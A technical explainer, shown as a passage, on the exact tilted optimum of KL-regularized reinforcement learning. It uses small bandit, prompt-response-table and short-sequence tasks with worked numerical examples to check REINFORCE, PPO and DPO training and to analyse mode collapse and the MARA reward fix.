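# Small tasks with an exactly known KL-regularized optimum: checking REINFORCE, PPO and DPO

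## The exact optimum and what it lets us check

KL-regularized reinforcement learning adjusts a working model using a numerical reward for each output and a penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers of language models use it in two main settings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on people's judgments, while in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks answers.

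A short formula gives the optimal policy for a KL-regularized objective without any training. Evaluating it requires a sum over every possible output, which is infeasible for a language model but easy for a task with five outputs, or a few thousand. On these small tasks, we can compare a trained policy with the exact optimum, output by output.

### The objective

A policy π assigns a probability π(y) to each possible output y. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Everything below holds for each prompt separately, so we omit the prompt from the notation. The reference policy π_ref is the model before reward training, which many papers call the base model. The reward r(y) is a single number for the whole output.

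The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the two policies:

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the natural log of the ratio of π's probability for the output to π_ref's. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under π_ref. The order of the policies matters because swapping them changes which policy's outputs the average runs over.

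Training then tries to maximize

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

where E_π[r(y)] is the average reward of the policy's outputs and β, a positive number, sets the price of moving away from the reference policy.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say that the KL penalty keeps the model near the outputs on which the learned reward is accurate, and that it preserves variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, emphasize variety more. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever output has the highest reward. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the training procedure explored every output.

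### Deriving the optimum

The derivation starts from a guess at the answer. Define

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The policy π* takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with reward, and divides by Z so that the results sum to one. Now measure the KL divergence from an arbitrary policy π to π*. The logarithm of π*(y) is log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z, so

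KL(π || π*) = E_π[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) ] − E_π[r(y)]/β + log Z

The first average on the right is KL(π || π_ref). Together with the reward term it makes −J(π)/β, which leaves KL(π || π*) = log Z − J(π)/β, or

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

The quantity β log Z depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can raise J only by shrinking KL(π || π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the unique maximizer of J and β log Z is the maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains the result in a similar way, without calculus. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, follows the more familiar method of setting the derivative of J to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one, then using the concavity of J to show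 that the solution is unique.

Calculus and the identity give the same optimal policy, but the identity is more useful for checking a training run because it also gives the exact shortfall of every other policy. A policy's shortfall in J equals β times its reverse KL to the optimum, π*, where "reverse" means that the KL averages over the trained policy's own outputs. This holds throughout training. If a model can represent only some distributions, the best policy it can reach is the one with the smallest reverse KL to π*.

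The shortfall is β times the reverse KL to the optimum. At β = 0.01, a policy only 0.01 below the maximum therefore has a reverse KL of 1, which is a large difference between distributions. When β is small, a J curve that has flattened near its maximum is weak evidence that the policy matches the optimum.

We call the optimum the tilted optimum, after the "tilted distribution" of information theory. Others call it a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. Notation also varies. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), β multiplies the reward inside the exponential, so a large β there corresponds to a small β here.

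The formula came from control theory. In *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, Todorov penalized a controller for the KL divergence between controlled and uncontrolled dynamics, and Kappen reached related results independently. Ziebart derived the same form for the special case of a uniform reference policy. According to Dymetman, language model researchers largely rediscovered the formula.

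### The optimum as conditional sampling

Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayes' rule, where the reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. They introduce an event, "the output is good", whose probability given y is exp(r(y)) when β is 1. A probability cannot exceed one, so they require rewards to be zero or negative. Any finite task can meet this requirement by subtracting the highest reward from every reward. This leaves π* unchanged, because it multiplies all the weights by the same constant, which dividing by Z removes.

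For general β the event has probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β), so we can sample exactly from the tilted optimum π* using the reference policy. We draw an output from the reference policy and keep it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. Otherwise we discard it and draw again. Training has reached the optimum exactly when the trained policy produces the same outputs at the same rates as this procedure.

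Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Choosing the reward and β defines the target, and training is one of several ways to approximate it. A model may perform poorly because the target was badly chosen or because training failed to approximate a good one. Comparing the policy with π* tests only the approximation. If a policy matches π* and its outputs are still poor, the reward or β was badly chosen.

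They also make a more ambitious claim, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They argue that the divergence must account for the success, because maximizing reward without a divergence term makes models degenerate, while methods that minimize a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. The identity cannot settle this, since it shows that both descriptions have the same objective, and the check is the same under either one. They concede a limitation that matters more here. Earlier experiments had found that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and the Bayesian reading does not explain why, because it describes only the policy that training should reach and not how training gets there.

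### A worked example

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses a task with five outputs, small enough to work by hand. Three outputs earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0. With β = 0.5, each rewarded output's reference probability is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.389, and each unrewarded output's by 1.

| Output | π_ref | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
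| y1 | 0.10 | 1 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.176 | 0.566 |
| y2 | 0.22 | 1 | 7.389 | 1.626 | 0.388 | 0.566 |
| y3 | 0.18 | 1 | 7.389 | 1.330 | 0.317 | 0.566 |
| y4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.060 | −1.434 |
| y5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.060 | −1.434 |

The products sum to Z ≈ 4.195, and dividing each product by Z gives π*. The tilted optimum produces a rewarded output 88% of the time, against 50% for the reference policy. Among the rewarded outputs the proportions have not changed: y2 is still 2.2 times as probable as y1. The unrewarded outputs keep about 12% of the probability, because at this β removing them altogether would cost more in KL than it would gain in reward. (As β shrinks towards zero that remainder disappears.)

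The last column is the log-ratio, log π*(y) − log π_ref(y). It has one value for all outputs with reward 1 and another for all outputs with reward 0. The two values differ by exactly 2, the difference in reward divided by β.

The filtering procedure gives the same answer. It keeps every rewarded draw and keeps each unrewarded one with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.135. About 57% of draws remain, and y1 makes up 0.10/0.568 ≈ 0.176 of those.

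We can confirm the identity by computing J from its definition for several policies and comparing it with β log Z = 0.5 × 1.434 ≈ 0.717. The table below includes the reference policy, the optimum, a policy that keeps the optimum's total probability on rewarded outputs but splits it evenly among the three, and a policy that always produces y1.

| Policy | Average reward | KL to π_ref | J | β × KL to π* |
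|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.217 |
| Tilted optimum | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.717 | 0 |
| Even split | 0.881 | 0.374 | 0.694 | 0.023 |
| Always y1 | 1.000 | 2.303 | −0.151 | 0.868 |

In every row the last two columns add up to 0.717, which makes a good first test of the code. If the two ways of computing J disagree for any policy, the code has an error, perhaps a KL divergence with its arguments swapped or β in place of 1/β.

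The policy that always produces y1 has the highest possible reward but the lowest J in the table, lower even than the untrained reference policy's. The even split has the same average reward as the optimum, so the reward alone would not reveal that it produces y1 two-thirds more often than the optimum does. Its J is only 0.023 lower, a difference that noise in a real training curve could easily hide.

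### Three ways to train towards it

REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) samples outputs from the current policy and updates the model's parameters to make each output more or less probable according to its reward. *Back to Basics* (2024) applies it to language models by treating a whole reply as a single action and including the KL penalty in the reward, which becomes r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Subtracting a baseline, such as the running mean of past rewards, makes the gradient estimate less noisy without biasing it. Dymetman uses "REINFORCE" for the case β = 0, so his statements that it does not distinguish between fully rewarded policies do not apply to the version with the penalty.

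Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also learns from the policy's own outputs, but makes several rounds of updates on each batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) limits those updates by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. Once the ratio leaves a band around 1, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out no longer improves the objective. The paper also describes a KL penalty, but that penalty measures distance from the previous iteration's policy and only limits the size of each step. In RLHF, the penalty for distance from π_ref is part of the reward, as in REINFORCE, and this is the penalty that determines π*.

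Direct preference optimization (DPO) draws no outputs during training and needs no separate reward model. It starts from pairs of outputs in which a person, or a rule, has preferred one to the other. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula for the optimum around to express the reward through the policy:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

DPO then assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. The unknown β log Z cancels in that difference, leaving a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimize on a fixed dataset. In the five-output example, a rewarded output should be preferred to an unrewarded one about 73% of the time, and two rewarded outputs should each be preferred half the time. Whether minimizing the loss leads to π* depends on which outputs the comparisons include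 and on what the model can represent.

The formula for π* gives the optimum of J, but Fan notes that it does not guarantee that any practical method reaches that optimum, because these methods optimize surrogates for J. We can only tell how close a method comes by comparing its result with π*.

### Why a language model forbids the direct check

Summing Z directly is infeasible for a large language model because Z has a term for every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. A developer can still estimate J by sampling replies, scoring them, and computing their log-probabilities under the trained and reference policies. But without the maximum of J, β log Z, the developer can't tell how far the estimate is from the optimum.

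Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over replies from the reference policy, so in principle we can estimate it from samples. Rafailov and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β as small as 0.05, a reply with reward 1 counts about 485 million times as much as a reply with reward 0. If high-reward replies are rare, the estimate depends on a few that the sample may miss unless it is very large.

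Building π* one token at a time also requires a sum over possible replies. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) studies the case in which the reward is the reference model's own log-probability for the whole reply. The tilted optimum is then the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. Even for this simple target, the probability of the next token depends on a sum over every possible continuation. Raising each next-token probability to the same power and rescaling takes less computation, but it generally gives a different distribution because it ignores how widely probability is spread over the continuations after each choice. With a vocabulary of three tokens and replies three tokens long, the whole sum has only 27 terms.

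## Choosing a task small enough to solve exactly

Building such a check requires choosing the outputs, the prompts, the reference policy, the reward, β, and the class of policies that training can reach. These choices determine which errors the comparison with π* can reveal. On a very simple task, a program with any of several different mistakes can still reach the right answer and pass the check.

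### The outputs

The smallest tasks are bandits, in which the policy makes one choice from a short list. Dymetman's task is a bandit with five outputs, and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses one with three. If the policy has a separate parameter for each output, it can represent π*, so when REINFORCE misses π*, the fault must lie in the code, the step size or the sampling. But a bandit's outputs have no parts, so two of them can't share a beginning the way two replies can start with the same words.

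A table of prompts and responses contains several bandits, one for each prompt, and usually a single network answers all the prompts. Xu and colleagues also built a table of 8 prompts and 8 responses, in which the best response to each prompt lies on the diagonal and the training comparisons cover only some of the pairs. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) used 4 prompts and 10 responses, of which four serve as preferred responses, four serve as rejected ones, and two never appear in a comparison. Both groups wanted to see where DPO puts probability when the data leave responses out, and those responses are easy to find in a table.

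The responses in a table are only index numbers, which limits the explanations a table can test. Yan and colleagues suggest that DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses along with rejected ones because the two often share tokens and patterns. Their table has no tokens, so if the same thing happens there, it must have another cause, such as the network's shared layers.

Short sequences supply the missing structure. In Dymetman's 27-sequence task, the policy writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three. The reward is 1 for the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match, and 0 for the rest. The policy now makes three choices in a row, and the reward for the last one depends on a choice made two steps earlier. Because the length is fixed, the policy never decides when to stop, so the task cannot reveal a drift towards longer or shorter replies. Allowing every length from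 zero to three would add that decision and raise the number of sequences only to 40.

| Task | Outputs to list | What we can study | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 3 or 5 | The training method alone | Any similarity between outputs |
| Prompt-response table | 64 (8 × 8) or 40 (4 × 10) | Sharing between prompts, gaps in the comparisons | Tokens |
| Short sequences | 27 | Choices that depend on earlier choices | Long outputs, and stopping if the length is fixed |

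With a vocabulary of K tokens and a fixed length T, there are K^T sequences. The count grows with both K and T, but exponentially with T, because each extra token in a sequence multiplies it by K.

| Vocabulary | Length | Sequences | Memory for one distribution (8 bytes each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 216 bytes |
| 3 | 10 | 59,049 | 0.5 MB |
| 3 | 15 | 14 million | 115 MB |
| 50 | 5 | 313 million | 2.5 GB |
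| 50,000 | 2 | 2.5 billion | 20 GB |
| 3 | 20 | 3.5 billion | 28 GB |

Running time usually becomes the limit before memory does. Dymetman computes exact gradients, which requires evaluating the policy on every sequence at every step, and takes 8,000 steps for each value of β. With 27 sequences, that is 216,000 evaluations. Sequences of length 10 would require 472 million, and sequences of length 15 would require 115 billion. As a rough guide, exact-gradient training of a small network is practical for up to tens of thousands of outputs, while a single comparison after training can cover many millions.

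### Prompts, reference policy, reward and β

If every prompt-response pair has its own parameter, the problem splits into unrelated bandits, and we learn nothing more about training by adding prompts. Extra prompts are useful when the policy shares parameters among them, because an update for one prompt then changes the policy's responses to the others.

Using several prompts can also expose a mistake in the normalizer Z, which differs from prompt to prompt. Zhang (2026) warns in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that methods that fit the log-ratio directly cannot replace Z with a mean reward taken across prompts. With only one prompt, a program that wrongly shares a fitted constant across prompts still gets the right answer. Two prompts are enough to catch this error if the reference policy does well on one and badly on the other.

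A uniform reference policy makes the arithmetic easy but hides a serious error: rewarding entropy without using π_ref. A policy's KL divergence from a uniform distribution over N outputs equals log N minus the policy's entropy, so a program with this error reaches exactly the same optimum as a correct one. With an uneven reference policy, the two optima differ. Dymetman generates one from small random logits, the unnormalized log-probabilities that a softmax turns into probabilities. Over eight such draws, the reference policy received the reward between 25% and 42% of the time, compared with a third of the time for a uniform policy.

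These reference policies are much flatter than a real language model, which puts most of its probability on a few continuations. They therefore leave out the case where a good output is so rare that sampling never produces it. We can add that case by hand, for example by giving one rewarded output a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. Yan and colleagues similarly set their starting probabilities by hand, giving a response 0.12 to imitate data sampled from the model itself and 0.02 to imitate data from elsewhere.

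Xu and colleagues go further and give one of their three actions a reference probability of exactly zero. This is a clean counterexample on paper but a poor setting for a training run, because a softmax policy always gives every output some probability. Its KL divergence from this reference is therefore infinite, and J is minus infinity throughout. Giving the action a tiny positive reference probability avoids the problem.

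To compute π*, we need a numerical reward for every output. Marking the best response to each prompt, as the two tables do, is enough to generate comparisons but does not determine π*. When the rewards come from a learned reward model, as in the PPO runs of Xu and colleagues, an 8-by-8 table has just 64 of them. We can compute the tilted optimum for both the learned and the true rewards, which lets us separate errors in the reward model from errors in the training that follows.

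An error in the reward changes the optimum. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) traces one apparent failure of KL-regularized REINFORCE to such an error. Venkatraman and colleagues had trained a model to turn an even mixture of 25 Gaussian clusters into an unevenly weighted one. REINFORCE with a KL penalty missed some of the clusters, which they took as evidence that such methods give inaccurate results. But their code used exp(r) as the reward when the target distribution required r, so its optimum was proportional to π_ref(y) exp(exp(r(y))/β). Deleu and colleagues suspect the error came from a difference in terminology, since "reward" in work on generative flow networks, a related family of samplers, means the exponential of the reward in reinforcement learning.

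After the correction, REINFORCE recovered the target. Deleu and colleagues also changed how the program collected its samples and where the KL penalty entered, so the reward may not have been the only cause of the poor fit. But the formula shows that the original program would have missed the target even with perfect training.

A binary reward would have made this mistake hard to recognize. Exponentiating rewards of 0 and 1 gives 1 and 2.718, and the gap of 1.718 has the same effect on π* as dividing β by 1.718, so the program looks correct but with the wrong β. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the gaps become 1.718 and 4.671, and no single β can reproduce the intended optimum. A graded reward is therefore worth running at least once, even if the real application uses a pass-or-fail check.

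π* depends on the reward r and β only through the ratio r/β. Doubling both leaves π* unchanged but doubles J and its gradient, so a step size that worked before may be too large. Testing a range of β values is better than testing one, because some errors are very hard to detect at moderate β. At a small value such as β = 0.01, a reward of 1 produces exp(100), which overflows single-precision arithmetic, so the program should work with logarithms and subtract the largest exponent before summing.

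### Computing the optimum one token at a time

For sequences we can often find π* without listing them, by working backwards from the end. Let s be a prefix, meaning the tokens written so far, and let s′ be the longer prefix after adding token a. For a complete sequence, set V(s) equal to its reward. For every shorter prefix, compute

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(V(s′)/β)

The optimal next-token probabilities are then

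π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((V(s′) − V(s))/β)

Deleu and colleagues prove this by multiplying the next-token probabilities along a complete sequence y. The reference probabilities multiply to π_ref(y). In the exponent, every intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave only the reward at the end and V at the start. The product is π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − V(start))/β), which is the tilted optimum with V(start) = β log Z. The recursion therefore gives both the maximum of J and the policy that attains it.

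We can work this through for the reward "first token equals last token". Suppose the reference policy draws every token independently, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for tokens 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 0.5. After the first token, the only fact that affects the reward is which token it was. If it has reference probability p, the last token will match it with probability p under the reference policy, so

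V = 0.5 log(1 − p + p e²)

The middle token changes nothing, so V is the same before and after it.

| First token | π_ref | V after it | π* for the first token | π* that the last token matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.612 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.535 | 0.255 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.412 | 0.133 | 0.649 |

One more step back gives V(start) ≈ 0.616. No first token earns a reward by itself, but the optimal policy writes token 0 first more often than the reference policy does because token 0 is the easiest to match later. The middle token keeps its reference probabilities. The optimal policy earns the reward 81.9% of the time, compared with 38% for the reference policy. Listing all 27 sequences gives the same figures.

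Zhang warns against replacing V(s) with the average reward that the reference policy would go on to earn from s. This shortcut gives a different policy, which Zhang's own token-level method deliberately aims for. In the example at β = 0.5, the shortcut gives token 0 a probability of 0.617 in first position, close enough to the correct 0.612 that we might mistake the difference for noise. At β = 0.1, it gives 0.908 instead of the correct 0.658.

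The recursion saves work by tracking only the first token instead of the whole prefix. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and length 20 there are about 10³⁴ sequences, but the recursion needs at most 50 values of V at each position. This works only if the reference policy also depends on little of the past. If each of its tokens depends on the one before, we have to track both the first token and the latest one. That means up to 2,500 values per position and about two million terms in all, which is still easy to compute. In Dymetman's random reference policy, the last token depends on both earlier tokens, so the recursion must track the whole prefix and saves nothing, though this hardly matters with only 27 sequences.

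Even when the recursion makes π* quick to compute, comparing the trained policy with it may take a lot of computation, because a network that reads the whole prefix can behave differently after each of the 10³⁴ histories. We can still sample outputs from the trained policy and average log π(y) − log π*(y), computing each term exactly, but we cannot inspect every output.

### What the policy can represent

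The simplest policy class has one independent logit for each output. It can represent π* exactly whenever the reference policy gives every output some probability, so any remaining distance from π* comes from training. Outputs affect each other only because their probabilities must sum to one, so raising one output's logit lowers every other output's probability in proportion to its current value.

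A small neural network, unlike independent logits, shares weights between prompts. Xu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both feed it a one-hot vector, a string of zeros with a single 1 marking the prompt, and read off a probability for each response. If its hidden layers are wide enough, the network can still represent every possible table. Its optimum is therefore the same as with independent logits, but training may reach it differently because an update for one prompt changes weights that the other prompts use. Comparing the two on the same table shows how much of an effect comes from this sharing.

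A restricted sequence model limits which distributions training can reach. Dymetman uses a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before. It has 21 logits, but one in each group of three is redundant, which leaves 14 free dimensions, while a full distribution over 27 sequences needs 26. The more important limit is that the third token depends only on the second, so the model cannot learn to repeat the first. If training makes token 0 more likely after a middle 0, the rewarded sequence 000 becomes more probable, but so do 100 and 200, which earn no reward. The model can prevent this only by avoiding the other first tokens, and at small β Dymetman's trained policies end up far from the optimum.

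It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some autoregressive models (which write one token at a time) and some simple checks, no autoregressive model can match the reference policy restricted to passing outputs. So larger models can have representation gaps too. But a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, still has access to the first token when it produces later ones, and losing that access entirely is a much cruder limitation than a real model is likely to have.

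The design is also flawed because it breaks an assumption of Dymetman's general argument, that the policy class contains the reference policy. The assumption holds when developers start training from a copy of the reference model, but in this experiment the reference policy's last token depends on both earlier tokens, and a bigram model cannot reproduce that dependence. The trained policy would therefore stay some distance from π* even at a very large β, where π* is practically the reference policy. If the reference policy were also a bigram model, this distance would disappear, and any gap that opened as β fell would come from the reward.

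A small transformer is the closest to the language models used in practice. It reads the whole prefix and uses the same weights at every position, so training on one sequence can affect all the others in ways that are hard to predict. Its failures are also the hardest to diagnose, because it is not known in advance exactly which distributions it can represent. It makes sense to start with independent logits and move to a transformer only after they have reached π*. If the transformer then falls short of π*, the cause is the new model or its training, because the reward, β and the computation of π* have not changed.

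### When the environment is random

So far the policy alone has determined the output, as it does in plain text generation, where the next prefix is the old one plus the chosen token. When a model calls tools, a search engine or another program also inserts text, and the same call may return different results. Zhang points out that the tilted formula, applied to whole trajectories including the tool results, can then describe behavior that no policy can produce.

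A single action is enough to show this. The policy has one thing it can do, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. There is no choice to make, so the policy always equals the reference policy, the KL penalty is zero, and J is exactly 1/2. The formula applied to the two trajectories gives

β log[(1 + e^(1/β))/2]

which is about 0.62 at β = 1 and about 0.93 at β = 0.1. The tilted distribution behind the figure of 0.62 has the coin landing on the winning side 73% of the time, and the policy has no influence over the coin. Someone who used 0.62 as the maximum would look in vain for the missing 0.12.

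With two actions, the error also affects which action looks best. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, the other gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the reference policy chooses each action half the time. Both actions have the same average reward, so the true optimum is the reference policy itself. Tilting whole trajectories at β = 0.1 instead puts 98.7% of the probability on the random-reward action, because the exponential gives much more weight to trajectories with a reward of 1.

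The correct recursion, which Zhang gives, averages over the environment before taking any exponential. For each action, let Q(s, a) be the average of V(s′) over the states that the environment may produce, and then compute

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

The optimal policy is π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). In the one-action example, Q and V are both 1/2. The same rule covers a noisy reward on a finished output, such as a rating that varies between raters. We average the ratings for each output, then compute π* from the averages.

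## What the optimum looks like before any training

We should look at π* before training anything. For some rewards and values of β, π* itself almost always produces the same output. A trained policy that does the same looks like the result of a bug, but a better algorithm would only bring it closer to π*.

### Comparing two outputs

Dividing the probability of one output under π* by that of another cancels Z:

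π*(y1) / π*(y2) = [π_ref(y1) exp(r1/β) / Z] / [π_ref(y2) exp(r2/β) / Z] = [π_ref(y1) / π_ref(y2)] exp((r1 − r2)/β)

Here r1 and r2 are the rewards of the two outputs. Because Z cancels, we can compute this ratio even for two replies from a large language model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to study which outputs the optimum favors.

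If the reference policy gives both outputs the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is just the exponential. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better output e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as probable as the other. To see the effect on a whole distribution, suppose 100 outputs have equal reference probabilities and rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.

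| β | π* for the best output | Fewest outputs holding 90% of π* | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 90 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 85 | 0.587 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 24 | 0.905 |
| 0.01 | 63.2% | 3 | 0.994 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 1 | 1.000 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the optimum's average reward by less than a tenth but reduces its number of main outputs from 24 to one.

A small β does not always concentrate π* this much, because reference probabilities can differ by equally large factors. If two 1,000-token replies differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, one is e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the other under the reference policy. At β = 0.001, this exactly offsets a reward that is 0.1 higher for the less probable reply.

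When two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under π* as under the reference policy at every β. This was the case in the five-output example at β = 0.5. If the reference policy produces one correct answer 1,000 times as often as another with equal reward, π* does too.

Equally rewarded outputs also keep their proportions when the KL penalty is reversed. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with KL(π_ref || π) as the penalty, the optimum is β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor multiplying π_ref again depends only on the reward, but it grows much more slowly than an exponential. In the five-output example at β = 0.5, the rewarded outputs would have a total probability of 81%, compared with 88% under the usual penalty. A program that swaps the arguments of the KL penalty therefore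 trains towards a different policy.

### Experiments with 100 outputs

GX-Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on a bandit with 100 outputs. Their policy had one logit per output, all starting at zero, so training began from the uniform distribution rather than the reference policy. They ran 3,000 steps of KL-regularized policy gradient with batches of 32 samples and the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.005.

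One experiment had two groups of high-reward outputs. The first had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference policy, and the second had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. Setting the ratio to 1 gives the β at which the optimum favors neither:

β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

π* gives more probability to the better-rewarded outputs than to the more familiar ones only when β is below this value. The trained policies switched from favoring the familiar outputs to favoring the better-rewarded ones between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. By the formula, an output with reward 1 is 0.79 times as probable as one with reward 0.75 at β = 0.15, 1.8 times as probable at β = 0.10, and about 10 billion times as probable at β = 0.01. Their probabilities are within a factor of two of each other only for β between about 0.10 and 0.21.

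In a second experiment, the outputs had equal reference probabilities but different rewards. At low β, the trained policy collapsed onto the output with the highest reward. At high β, it covered more of the good outputs, though still unevenly, and gave more probability to poor ones. In a third experiment, all the correct outputs had the same reward, and the trained policy never gave those that were rare under the reference policy more probability than the common ones.

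These results match the formula's predictions, but they are an easy test of training. With 100 separate logits, the policy can represent π* exactly. It also starts uniform, so at first it samples every output about 1% of the time, even those that are rare under the reference policy. A language model starts from the reference policy and may never sample the rare outputs.

### Whether the objective causes the collapse

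GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that loss of variety follows naturally from solving the problem correctly. In their first version, they wrote that with typical settings the optimum is often "by definition unimodal". In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they made the milder claim that common settings, such as a small β or equal rewards for all correct answers, "tend to" concentrate the optimum on a single high-reward region.

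The argument is strong when rewards are unequal and β is small. It is weaker when rewards are equal, because π* is then exactly as varied among correct answers as the reference policy was. In that case, a trained policy that has narrowed to one correct answer has missed the optimum, unless the reference policy already strongly favored that answer.

One of the paper's own experiments seems to be a case of this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the original model preferred. But π* has the same odds of 1 against 2 as the original model, whatever the β or seed. The runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached π*, and those that settled on 1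 can have done so only if the original model almost never answered 2. The paper describes the collapse as a result of the training, so some of it probably came from the training process and not from the objective.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the average reward instead, and treats the KL penalty as a counteracting term that needs careful tuning. For unequal rewards, this is largely a different description of the same optimum, since π* depends on r and β only through r/β. When correct answers have equal rewards, the average reward favors none of them over the others, so it cannot make a single answer the unique optimum. Any pressure towards one answer has to come from how training proceeds.

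As a remedy, the paper divides each outcome's reward by the current policy's probability of producing it. The probabilities then cancel in the average reward, which equals the sum of the original rewards for every policy that can produce all the outcomes. So the remedy can only work if the program treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. Without a KL penalty, training then pushes each outcome's probability towards a value proportional to its reward.

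### Changing the reward to spread the optimum

If π* is too concentrated, we can change the reward until π* has the shape we want. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). They choose a threshold for a good output and an anchor z, the good output with the highest reference probability. Every good output y then receives the reward

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

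while the other outputs keep their original rewards. The second term gives a bonus to good outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. Substituting the new reward into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y) and leaves every good output with the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β).

In the five-output example, the anchor is y2, with a reference probability of 0.22. At β = 0.5, the reward rises from 1 to 1.394 for y1 and from 1 to 1.100 for y3. Under the new optimum, the three rewarded outputs each have a probability of 0.302. Their total probability rises from 0.88 to 0.91 because of the bonuses for y1 and y3.

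The bonuses are tiny when β is small; at β = 0.001, an output 10 million times rarer than the anchor receives only 0.016. In the random-number task, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. This shows that the new reward is useful, but not that the original optimum caused the collapse, because the bonus pushes against an imbalance whatever its cause.

MARA also discards the reference policy's relative probabilities for good outputs, which favor the more natural ones. This could be a serious problem for long text. Suppose that ten sensible correct replies each have a reference probability of 0.01, and a million strange ones that also pass the check each have a probability of 10⁻⁹. The strange replies make up about 1% of the correct output under the original optimum and 99.999% under the MARA optimum. Training that stops early, or never samples the strange replies, may not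 reach that percentage.

Unlike the formula, the algorithm picks its anchor from each sampled batch, so the anchor can change from one batch to the next, and the target can change with it. For an exact comparison on a small task, we should choose one anchor from the full list and keep it fixed.

### What full support guarantees

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They train one model to insert errors into correct reasoning steps and another to detect them, each with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. In an appendix they prove that if the reference policy has full support (gives every output nonzero probability), so does π*. They conclude that the error-writing model cannot collapse to a deterministic or "low-support" distribution.

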